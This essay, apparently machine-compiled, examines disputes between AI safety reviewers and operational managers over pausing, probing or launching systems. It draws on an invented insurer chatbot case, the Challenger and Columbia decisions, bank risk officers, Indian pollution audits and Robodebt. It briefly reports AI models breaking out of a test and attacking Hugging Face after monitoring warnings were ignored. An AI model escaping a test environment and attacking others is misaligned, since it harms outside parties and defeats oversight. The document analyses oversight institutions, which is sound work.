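# Why safety teams and operational leaders clash over pausing or examining a working AI system

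## What the two sides disagree about

In organisations that build or run AI systems, some staff are responsible for finding out what could go wrong with a system, while some managers are responsible for getting it into use and keeping it there. They clash over pausing it when it does well by the organisation's own measures but a reviewer is still worried. Engineers and managers had similar disputes over spacecraft long before anyone had them over AI, and by 2026 these disputes had reached the companies that train the most capable models.

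In an invented case, a health insurer has built a new version of the assistant that answers customers' questions about their cover. The new version had shorter calls and higher customer ratings in an A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old. Launch is set for Monday. On the Thursday before, a tester reports that the assistant has confidently advised several customers with long-term illnesses not to bother appealing against a refused claim. She does not know why it does this, or how often, and asks for two weeks to find out. The product manager has to consider a hospital group whose contract starts on Monday and a call centre that has already let its temporary staff go.

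Both sides are being reasonable. Safety teams and operational leaders may agree on how likely it is that something is badly wrong and still disagree about who has to prove it and who bears the consequences if the guess is wrong.

The tester belongs to the safety team, which means any staff whose job is to find and report what could go wrong, whether they work in safety, ethics, legal, audit or test. The product manager is an operational leader, a manager or official responsible for delivering, running or launching a system. The tester wants a pause, which is a stop to the system, its training or its launch until somebody has answered a question. She might settle for a probe, a closer examination with or without a stop. If the product manager launches on Monday against her advice, that is an override. The insurer may also have a launch gate, a check that a system must pass before it moves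 to the next stage. In that case he needs her approval or a waiver, which is formal permission to run the system without meeting a safety requirement.

### Between stopping and carrying on

An argument about a launch tends to shrink to yes or no, though there is a good deal of room in between. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents and listed what a developer can do about an AI model already in use: bar certain users, cap how often anyone may use it, switch off features, forbid particular uses, or shut it down. All of this presupposes that the developer still controls access. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot call it back. Before a launch there are also delay and the small trial, which software engineers call canarying. For the insurer the choices would look roughly like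 this:

| Choice | What the insurer does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Launches on Monday with the usual monitoring | Any fault reaches every customer at once |
| Probe while running | Launches, and has staff read a sample of answers every day | Staff time; customers meet the fault before the reviewers do |
| Small trial | Gives the new version to one customer in fifty | Those customers carry the risk, and a rare fault may not show |
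| Restrict | Launches, but sends questions about appeals to a person | Longer waits for some; reworded questions may slip through |
| Delay | Launches two weeks later | Contract penalties, temporary staff to rehire |
| Roll back | Launches, then returns to the old version if the worry proves right | The old version's faults come back; partners must redo their work |
| Shut down | Withdraws the assistant altogether | Customers with no other channel lose the service |

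Stopping a system becomes more disruptive over time, as more people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had come to depend on either. Shutting down a model on which other firms have built their products can break those products and drive customers to a competitor. In some industries, people could die. O'Brien and colleagues advise setting a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for severe ones. In the insurer's case, that would favour sending the appeals questions to a person at once and debating the rest afterwards.

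The severity of a suspected fault matters as much as its likelihood. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running online services, compares two faults in an address-book application. If profile pictures occasionally fail to load, engineers can fix the problem while the service runs. If one user can see another's private contacts, it is appropriate to take the whole service down during the repair.

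Developers can also give some people early access to the most capable models. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare a public release with one that goes to defenders first and leaves attackers a generation of models behind. In its calculations, the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' tools, not on how powerful the newest tool is, though the inputs are estimates. A model withheld from the public can still be used inside the company. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both developers were debating in November 2026 whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal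 use than about public releases.

### Money, careers and words

Budget dependence means that reviewers must get their money, staff, computing power or time from people who gain if the system keeps running. At the insurer, the product manager's department pays the tester's salary and owns the servers on which she would replay old conversations. He can delay her review without forbidding it by saying that the servers are busy until the end of the quarter. The arrangement is common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, privacy and safety of AI products. In many of the studies, these people had to work within timetables and budgets set by model developers or product teams, and some said this left time only for superficial checks.

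Pay, promotion, reputation and job security give people on both sides a career incentive to favor their own side. The product manager's bonus depends on what happens on Monday, and he will probably be running another product by the time a wrongly advised customer takes the insurer to court. The tester gets credit for the faults she finds, and if her two weeks turn up nothing, her colleagues will remember it when she next asks for a review. Google describes the same split among its own engineers. It judges product developers largely on speed and reliability engineers on whether the service stays up, and each group knows things that the other does not. Safety staff run the greater risk, though. The posts that Deng and colleagues describe are often insecure, and leaders push back when a review would cost money or delay a launch.

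The two sides can frame the same request as diligence or as disruption. In writing to the board, the tester calls the fortnight "a final check on advice to sick customers", while the product manager calls it "a last-minute blocker". The choice of words sometimes determines whether a review happens at all. Google's *Introduction* to the same handbook describes the conventional set-up, where one team writes software and another runs it, and developers who face a launch review learn to have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that competition between AI companies pushes them to treat safety work as friction. Its title borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for gradually coming to accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed.

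Google uses a procedure that should reduce disagreement over when to release new software. Product managers set a target for how reliable a service must be over a quarter, and a monitoring system measures its actual reliability. The failures that the target allows are the "error budget", and new releases continue as long as some of it is left. If the target is to answer 99.999 per cent of requests, the budget is 0.001 per cent, and an incident that fails 0.0002 per cent of the quarter's requests uses up a fifth of it. As the budget runs down, developers start to ask for more testing, because running out would stop their own launches.

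The scheme works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch, as Google acknowledges. It also needs failures that a machine can easily count, such as crashed requests. Bad advice in a confident tone is hard to count, at least until somebody has worked out what to look for, and the tester wants the two weeks to do that.

### The case for carrying on

Delay also harms people. At the insurer, customers wait forty minutes for an answer that the new assistant would give in one minute, and some of them are ill. When the system finds security holes or helps doctors, the people who go without it may lose much more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that a release committee list every group its decision affects and estimate each group's chance of getting the capability with and without the release. Withholding a model delays defenders who have no good substitute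 and may not hinder attackers who do.

Testing also has no natural end. Google estimates that a further step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. In its example, raising availability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth $900 to a service that earns $1 million. Wrong advice to sick people is more serious than downtime, but the same reasoning applies. Someone has to decide when another test is no longer worth doing, and a reviewer who bears none of the burden of testing may ask for too much.

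Many alarms are also false, and false alarms do damage. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if monitors raise them too easily, staff come to treat every alert as noise and companies pull models for nothing. They also offer another of the operational side's better arguments, which is that some faults appear only in real use, when a system meets other software or people use it in ways no tester imagined. Two more weeks in the laboratory would not find those faults. This is a strong argument for a small, closely watched trial, but a much weaker one for releasing the new version to everyone right away.

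The two sides also disagree about competition. A firm that withdraws a model loses revenue immediately, and its customers go to a less careful rival. The fictional scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes such a dispute. A safety team wants to suspend a suspect system, the company's leaders consider the evidence circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the competitor is both close and careless, a pause by one company may not make the world safer.

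### The case for stopping to look

The insurer's measures cannot show the harm that worries the tester. A customer who takes the assistant's advice and drops her appeal may well give the call five stars, because it was short and friendly and she does not know that she has lost anything. Harm of this sort falls on people outside the organisation and shows up late, if at all, whereas the organisation bears the cost of delay right away and can put a figure on it. Outsiders were also harmed in 2026. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (2026) that OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, months after executives had dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring.

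Good results over a short trial are weak evidence about damage that takes a year to develop. Launching also carries risk. Most outages of Google's services follow from deploying a change, according to an article published by USENIX (2015), an association of computing professionals. If a system has changed since last month, its good performance then is weaker evidence that it will run well now.

Outside pressure may not make up for the difference. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who attack AI systems to find their faults, quotes an engineer at an online retailer who thought regulators were unlikely to single his company out. He said the company would not be the least compliant on safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". He is only one engineer, and unusually frank, but his reasoning makes business sense where regulators punish only the worst offender.

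### Who has to prove what

Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove their case, those who say the system is safe or those who say it is not. If the tester has to show that the assistant does harm, she needs the two weeks to gather the evidence that would justify granting them. But the manager will never launch anything if he has to show that it does no harm.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code from July 2025, puts the burden on developers of the most advanced models. It commits a company to judging a model's large-scale risks acceptable before selling it, and otherwise to adding safeguards and assessing again. The chapter applies the precautionary principle where data are too thin for a full assessment, and it also calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. But the company judges its own model, so the safety team and operational leaders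 still have to settle their dispute internally. Companies can write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to use in a given setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of and may give false comfort.

Written promises to stop are often vague about what would trigger a stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company had committed to pausing development "when necessary" but gave too little detail on what would make it necessary. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests writing into the release decision what would reopen it. The insurer could launch on Monday, send appeals questions to a person, and agree beforehand how many bad answers in the daily sample would make it restore the old version.

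### How good the evidence is

Some accounts of real disputes are much stronger evidence than others. An inquiry that can compel documents and testimony, such as the Australian royal commission on the automated welfare debts known as Robodebt, can establish who knew what and when. But such inquiries usually begin after a disaster, when warnings look clearer than they did at the time. A company's own post-mortem, such as OpenAI's on the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, contains details that no outsider could get, but the company chooses which details to include.

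Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good evidence of how the work feels to the people who do it, but they cannot show what a larger budget would have changed. People who review AI for a living also have their own reasons to think that review deserves more money.

Leaks can document a single exchange precisely. The New York Times saw the messages in which OpenAI's employees raised their worries, and it printed the company's reply that it takes such concerns seriously. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, but people who are content seldom contact reporters. Public documents are even weaker evidence of what happens in internal discussions. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) used them to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concluded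 that ethics review can remain part of a company's formal structure while losing influence over decisions. Organisational scholars call this kind of gap between stated policy and practice decoupling. All four companies had already been through public controversies over oversight, so the comparison can illustrate decoupling but can't show how common it is.

A more serious problem with every kind of source is that an override that ends in harm leads to an inquiry or at least a headline, while one that ends well attracts no attention. Nobody knows the total number of overrides, so nobody can work out how often the reviewers were right. Suppose the public knows of ten overrides that went wrong. If managers overrode their reviewers twenty times in all, the reviewers were right half the time, but if managers did so two thousand times, the reviewers were right one time in two hundred.

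Pauses are no easier to count. A needless one may delay a product by two weeks, and outsiders have no reason to hear about it. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), reported a rare public case in which the safety side prevailed, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Even in that case, nobody can observe what the model would have done if the company had released it.

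## What spaceflight, banking and pollution audits showed, 1986 to 2013

The best-documented dispute over a launch took place by telephone on the evening of 27 January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold the next morning. Their managers withdrew the advice before midnight. The shuttle exploded 73 seconds after lift-off (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, questioned people from every site on the call, and its record lets readers follow the argument almost hour by hour.

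### The call about the cold

Each booster came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Since 1982 NASA had listed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after a flight had come back with damage to a secondary ring, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, put a formal constraint on later launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

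On the afternoon of the 27th, Thiokol's staff in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch pad would fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight and be about 26°F at the planned launch time. In a first call, at 5.45 p.m., they thought the launch should wait a few hours, until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood this as advice to delay and wanted to warn Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he had heard only questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

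The second call began at 8.45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber stiffens, so sealing a joint with it is like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A stiff ring takes longer to move into place. The joint also flexes open in the first fraction of a second after ignition, and if the first ring is late, the second may no longer be able to seal either. His main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature of any flight so far. Hot gas had got past the first ring and left black soot. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak had been much smaller.

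NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, to quantify his concern, and he could not. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber seals behaved in the cold. In a memo written before that, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he urged Thiokol's managers to set up a team with the booster joint as its first priority, or risk losing a flight.

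Some of the numbers he needed were already in the flight records. That night's discussion of temperature covered only flights with damaged seals. Investigators later included the undamaged flights and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with seal damage was about one in 300.

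Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, ended the presentation by recommending against any launch with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy replied that the data did not change NASA's reasoning for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that the new rule might prevent NASA from flying until April. He had a point about the 53°F figure, which was only the coldest temperature Thiokol had experience of. No test had shown it to be the limit of safety. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood why NASA questioned the figure. But he told the NASA managers he couldn't see why anyone would accept a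 launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which the motor was supposed to be qualified. He added that if something went wrong, he would not want to be the person explaining it to a board of inquiry.

### How Thiokol changed its mind

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes off the line, but the discussion in Utah lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said a management decision was necessary. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not getting through. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision without the engineers.

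They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still hold, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Mason testified that tests had come up in the discussion in which rings still sealed after large pieces were cut from them. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

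Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He noticed the change only several days later, though Boisjoly had felt it during the call. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out during questioning that nobody could have met such a demand. Most of the joints did hold the next day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. An engineer may be able to show that a seal becomes less reliable in the cold without being able to show that it will fail tomorrow.

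NASA's managers did not think they had done anything unusual. Hardy described penetrating questions like those in many earlier reviews. His account is plausible, and it may explain how the burden of proof shifted without anyone deciding to shift it. The managers normally questioned a contractor's case for launching. This time they questioned the case against launching just as hard, and the side that wanted to stop now had the weaker argument.

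Hardy's promise not to launch against the contractor's advice gave Thiokol something close to a veto, so strictly speaking NASA never overrode its reviewer. Thiokol's managers overrode their own engineers, and the Rogers Commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer". The finding describes a clear case of budget dependence, although it rests on inference. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. But the engineers had not changed their minds, and NASA had just made its displeasure clear.

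The objectors' careers also suffered. After McDonald testified, Thiokol took responsibilities away from him. It gave him a leading role in redesigning the joint only after a public outcry that reached Congress.

More senior managers heard little about the dispute. At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy later said that his level of management had resolved the question, and that he needed no waiver because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. The next morning an ice inspection team measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster. The team did not report the reading because no rule covered surface temperature.

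### Broken rules or accepted ones

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed process. It concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, that the waivers had come at the expense of safety, and that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. Most early accounts followed this reading, describing managers under pressure to launch who hid or ignored a danger their engineers could see.

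Diane Vaughan, the sociologist whose term "normalisation of deviance" appears earlier, re-examined the records and reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). By her account, the managers broke no rules. Waivers were an ordinary procedure with their own paperwork and review, although outsiders saw them as a licence to ignore safety. She traced the disaster to the risks that engineers and managers had together learned to accept over several years. When a ring came back eroded, engineers studied it, worked out how much more erosion the seal could survive, and classed the risk as acceptable. When the next ring came back worse, they compared it with the one they had already accepted. Each step rested on a technical argument, which each successful flight seemed to confirm.

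Much of the testimony fits Vaughan's account. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that the booster project's staff did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so they did not log it, and no report tracked the problem from flight to flight. Mulloy still maintained after the accident that he had followed the procedure. Even Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. Vaughan also explains that Boisjoly's evidence counted for so little because NASA's engineering culture favored measurements, and he had only soot, photographs and a strong suspicion to offer.

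The two accounts imply different remedies. If the managers hid a danger, NASA needed to make sure that warnings reached senior officials. But if everyone had come to see erosion as normal, senior officials might well have heard the warning and agreed with Mulloy. Several officials, including the launch director, testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known, but they said this after seven people had died, and nobody can check what they would have done.

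Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years before the launch, when both engineers and managers kept agreeing to fly. It explains the last half-hour less well, because the engineers who had accepted erosion for years were objecting to this launch, and their managers knew it. The Commission's emphasis on the customer better explains the reversal in that half-hour.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

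A second example of normalisation of deviance began on 16 January 2003, when insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during its climb and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, when the shuttle was in orbit and working normally, but they could not tell from the film whether it had done any damage. NASA and contractor engineers assessing the strike wanted the Department of Defense to photograph the wing. This would have been a probe in the simplest sense, and it did not require anyone to stop anything.

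The engineers sent their request for photographs through several channels. Managers wanted to know whether there was a mandatory need for them, found nobody who would state one through the official route, and dropped the matter. The accident board later pointed out that the engineers needed the photographs to show that they needed the photographs. Instead, the engineers used a computer model based on tests with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. They told managers that they saw no threat to the flight, but they also reported uncertainties, which received little attention. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

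The managers refused partly because foam had struck shuttles on many flights and every one had come home, so they treated it as a maintenance issue. Turning the shuttle to face a camera would also have used time set aside for experiments. They doubted that anyone could do anything about a damaged wing in orbit, and an inspection is of little use if no result could change what people do next. The accident board later tested this assumption and judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been very difficult but might have been feasible if managers had learned of the damage early. Nobody had ever tried such a rescue, and it would have put a second crew at risk. Still, the managers had dismissed the benefit of inspecting the wing before they knew how badly it was damaged.

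### An authority with its own money

In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported similarities to the Challenger disaster. Graham Warwick, reporting on the board's findings, noted that NASA's shuttle budget and workforce had shrunk by 40 per cent in the 1990s and that cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member.

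The board wanted NASA to hand those decisions to an independent Technical Engineering Authority. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would maintain the technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would also run the hazard reporting system, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for the schedule or the programme's costs, so a programme manager could not cut its budget or hold it to a launch date.

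Under such an arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint in 1985, and someone outside the booster project would have decided whether erosion was an anomaly. But if Vaughan is right, independently funded engineers trained in the same agency might have accepted the same arguments about margins, even with no launch date of their own to protect.

PBS (2003) reported that Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, promised to comply fully with the board's recommendations. NASA's (2004) plan for applying the lessons of Columbia across the agency described a new NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which drew on specialists from across the country and carried out independent tests, analyses and reviews. Engineers could take questions there that a programme did not want to fund. But the board had also asked for independent power to decide on waivers, which is stronger than the power to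 test and advise. NASA later gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers outside the programmes' chain of command.

Leaders still overrode safety objections under the new arrangement. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Michael Griffin, by then NASA's administrator, decided to launch. He argued that the crew of a damaged shuttle could take shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue, so the risk was mainly to the vehicle. Discovery flew in July and came home safely, though one safe flight is poor evidence that he judged the risk correctly. Unlike in 1986, the objection reached the person who made the decision, and he publicly explained why he overrode it.

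### Risk managers in American banks

Two lost shuttles are too few to show whether independent reviewers make organisations safer in general, but banks provide more cases. Their risk managers, whose job is to limit losses from lending and trading, face much the same difficulty as a safety team because the business they want to restrain is usually making money at the time.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, measured the standing of risk managers at American bank holding companies, the parent firms that own banks. For a draft two years earlier, they had collected details by hand on the 74 largest publicly listed companies. They recorded whether a firm had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They combined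 these measures into a single index using principal component analysis, which weights related measures so that one number captures as much of their variation as possible. An alternative version of the index, in an appendix, also included the risk committee's experience and whether there was a line of reporting to the board.

Pay is a crude measure of influence, but it is public and harder to fake than a job title. A bank can appoint a chief risk officer to satisfy a regulator, but it is unlikely to pay one nearly as much as the chief executive just for appearances.

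According to Ellul and Yerramilli, firms that scored higher on risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better operating results and share returns, and lower tail risk, meaning the risk of rare but very large losses. The 2010 draft found that firms with a high score in 2006 held less of the private mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis, which may partly explain these results. From 1995 to 2010, firms with a high score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next.

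Cautious banks may appoint stronger risk managers, so the managers may not be the reason those banks do better. A risk-averse board might hire a respected risk officer, pay her well, and separately tell its traders to avoid risky mortgages. If the bank then did well in the crisis, the risk officer would get credit for a result that came from the board's instructions to its traders.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this in their draft by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any constant difference in temperament between banks. They also used statistical methods meant to allow for risk and risk controls influencing each other. These precautions are sensible but do not fully solve the problem. A board that turns cautious in 2004 may promote its risk officer that year and reduce lending over the next two, and the figures would look the same as if the officer had caused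 the reduction.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a risk committee did not on average reduce a bank's risk. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, since a bank may need help taking risks well rather than taking fewer. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required such committees at larger banks. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the possibility that banks complied with the law but treated the new posts and committees as a nuisance, which would be decoupling. A committee with no influence would change little, so the findings on committees do not contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, whose index measured rank and pay as well as whether a post existed.

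### Who pays the auditor

Random assignment removes the problem of cautious organisations choosing strong reviewers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used it to study environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and sent the readings to the pollution regulator.

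The system barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could take away the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

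The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions during the audit years 2009 and 2010. Random assignment put 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee for an audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year 35,000 to 52,500, depending on accuracy |
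| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random fifth of them |

Duflo and colleagues called the repeat measurements back-checks. Teams from the colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. Towards the end of the study, they also visited a sample of plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the teams' measurements.

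Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for particles in chimney smoke, and that 73 per cent of all plants were only just within it. The back-checks showed that 59 per cent of plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent.

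In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied than at plants that had hired them directly. The change therefore cannot be explained by more honest auditors signing up for the new system. For a safety team, this is perhaps the study's most useful finding, since it suggests that the same reviewers can report more or less truthfully depending on the terms of their employment.

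The experiment does not show which of the changes mattered most. Under the new system, auditors were paid from a central pool, received a higher fee, had no say over which plants they audited, and faced a one-in-five chance of someone repeating their measurements. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who wants the plant's business next year still has a reason to be lenient, even if the money comes from a central pool. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings as before.

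Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus probably had an effect of its own. But the comparison between years was not randomized, and something else may have changed at the same time.

A factory's smoke also differs from most of what a safety team examines, because two people with the same equipment can measure it a few days apart and expect similar results. Nobody could have back-checked Boisjoly's judgement about the O-rings in that way before the launch. Paying AI reviewers from a central pool would protect them from a manager who controls their salaries or computing power, but someone would still need a way to tell a careful review from a careless one.

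Plants cut their pollution in response to the more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off power and water in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a reading was only slightly too high. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

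## Welfare agencies and automated decisions, 2014 to 2023

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used tax records to claim back welfare payments that people had supposedly received in error. A government lawyer questioned its legal basis before it began, yet officials used the disputed method to raise debts from July 2015 until November 2019. The scheme applied a fixed rule to records of people's pay and used no machine learning. But like the insurer's assistant, it looked successful by its operator's own measures, and the officials who doubted it asked questions that could have stopped the launch.

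The Robodebt Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the commission, the government handed over more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses gave evidence. The Attorney-General's Department condensed the findings in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, which gives an unusually full account of who warned whom and when.

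### How averaging created debts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy governing them. The law based a person's benefit for each fortnight on their earnings in that fortnight, but the tax office had only the total each employer had paid them over a longer period, often the whole year. Human Services estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing that total evenly among the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

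Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her employer's return lists her as employed for the whole year, so the department spreads her pay over 26 fortnights and concludes that she hid $1,000 of income each time she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (an invented rate), she appears to have been overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights. She now owes $5,850 plus a 10 per cent penalty, although she claimed only what the law allowed.

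Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount all year. It would also have worked in this case if the employer had given the correct dates. Before Robodebt, officials rarely used it, and usually when the recipient agreed or other evidence supported the result.

According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, compliance officers had previously examined each file and could ask employers for details. Under the new scheme, recipients received a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online, and if they did not reply or could not explain it, the department applied the average. Some had to find evidence of what they had earned five years earlier. The burden of proof had shifted, as it had in the call about Challenger, but welfare recipients had far fewer means of meeting it.

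The department had a practical reason for automating the work. It had found 866,857 possible overpayments in three years of records, while its staff had been reviewing about 20,000 cases from each year. Some people had received too much, and a government is entitled to recover public money. But a discrepancy between two records does not prove an overpayment. Officials had also used the results from the cases already reviewed as a guide to hundreds of thousands of others, whereas the Royal Commission thought the reviewed cases had probably yielded most of the money that could be recovered.

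### The warning of 2014 and the budget of 2015

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which was under growing pressure to do more reviews. In June 2014, its officials wrote that legislation was "not a barrier", citing a section of the Social Security Act that allowed averaging. The Royal Commission found that they had completely misunderstood the section, which applied only in particular circumstances. It found no evidence that the two officials mainly responsible, neither of whom was a lawyer, knew at the time that the plan was unlawful.

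Their colleagues at Social Services had the expertise to correct them. Later that year, a lawyer there approved advice that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In the same year, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. The figure does not measure the size of the differences, but it should have worried anyone planning to bill people for averaged debts.

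In January 2015, a Social Services official strongly advised against the proposal, and his department sent its objections to Human Services, believing that Parliament would have to change the law first. On 23 January, Human Services returned a draft from which a manager had removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" and any mention of new legislation. Social Services restored its advice in softer language. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a brief that noted the plan needed legislative change but did not make clear that averaging was the reason.

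Even that warning was gone by the time the proposal reached the Cabinet committee that approves spending. The text now included an assurance of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). This was only 41 days after the first brief went to the minister.

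Some at Social Services may have believed their objection had succeeded, since the text no longer mentioned averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, did not know Human Services would go ahead with averaging. But it concluded that she had avoided asking too closely, because Human Services resisted her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal to proceed.

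### Savings that were already in the budget

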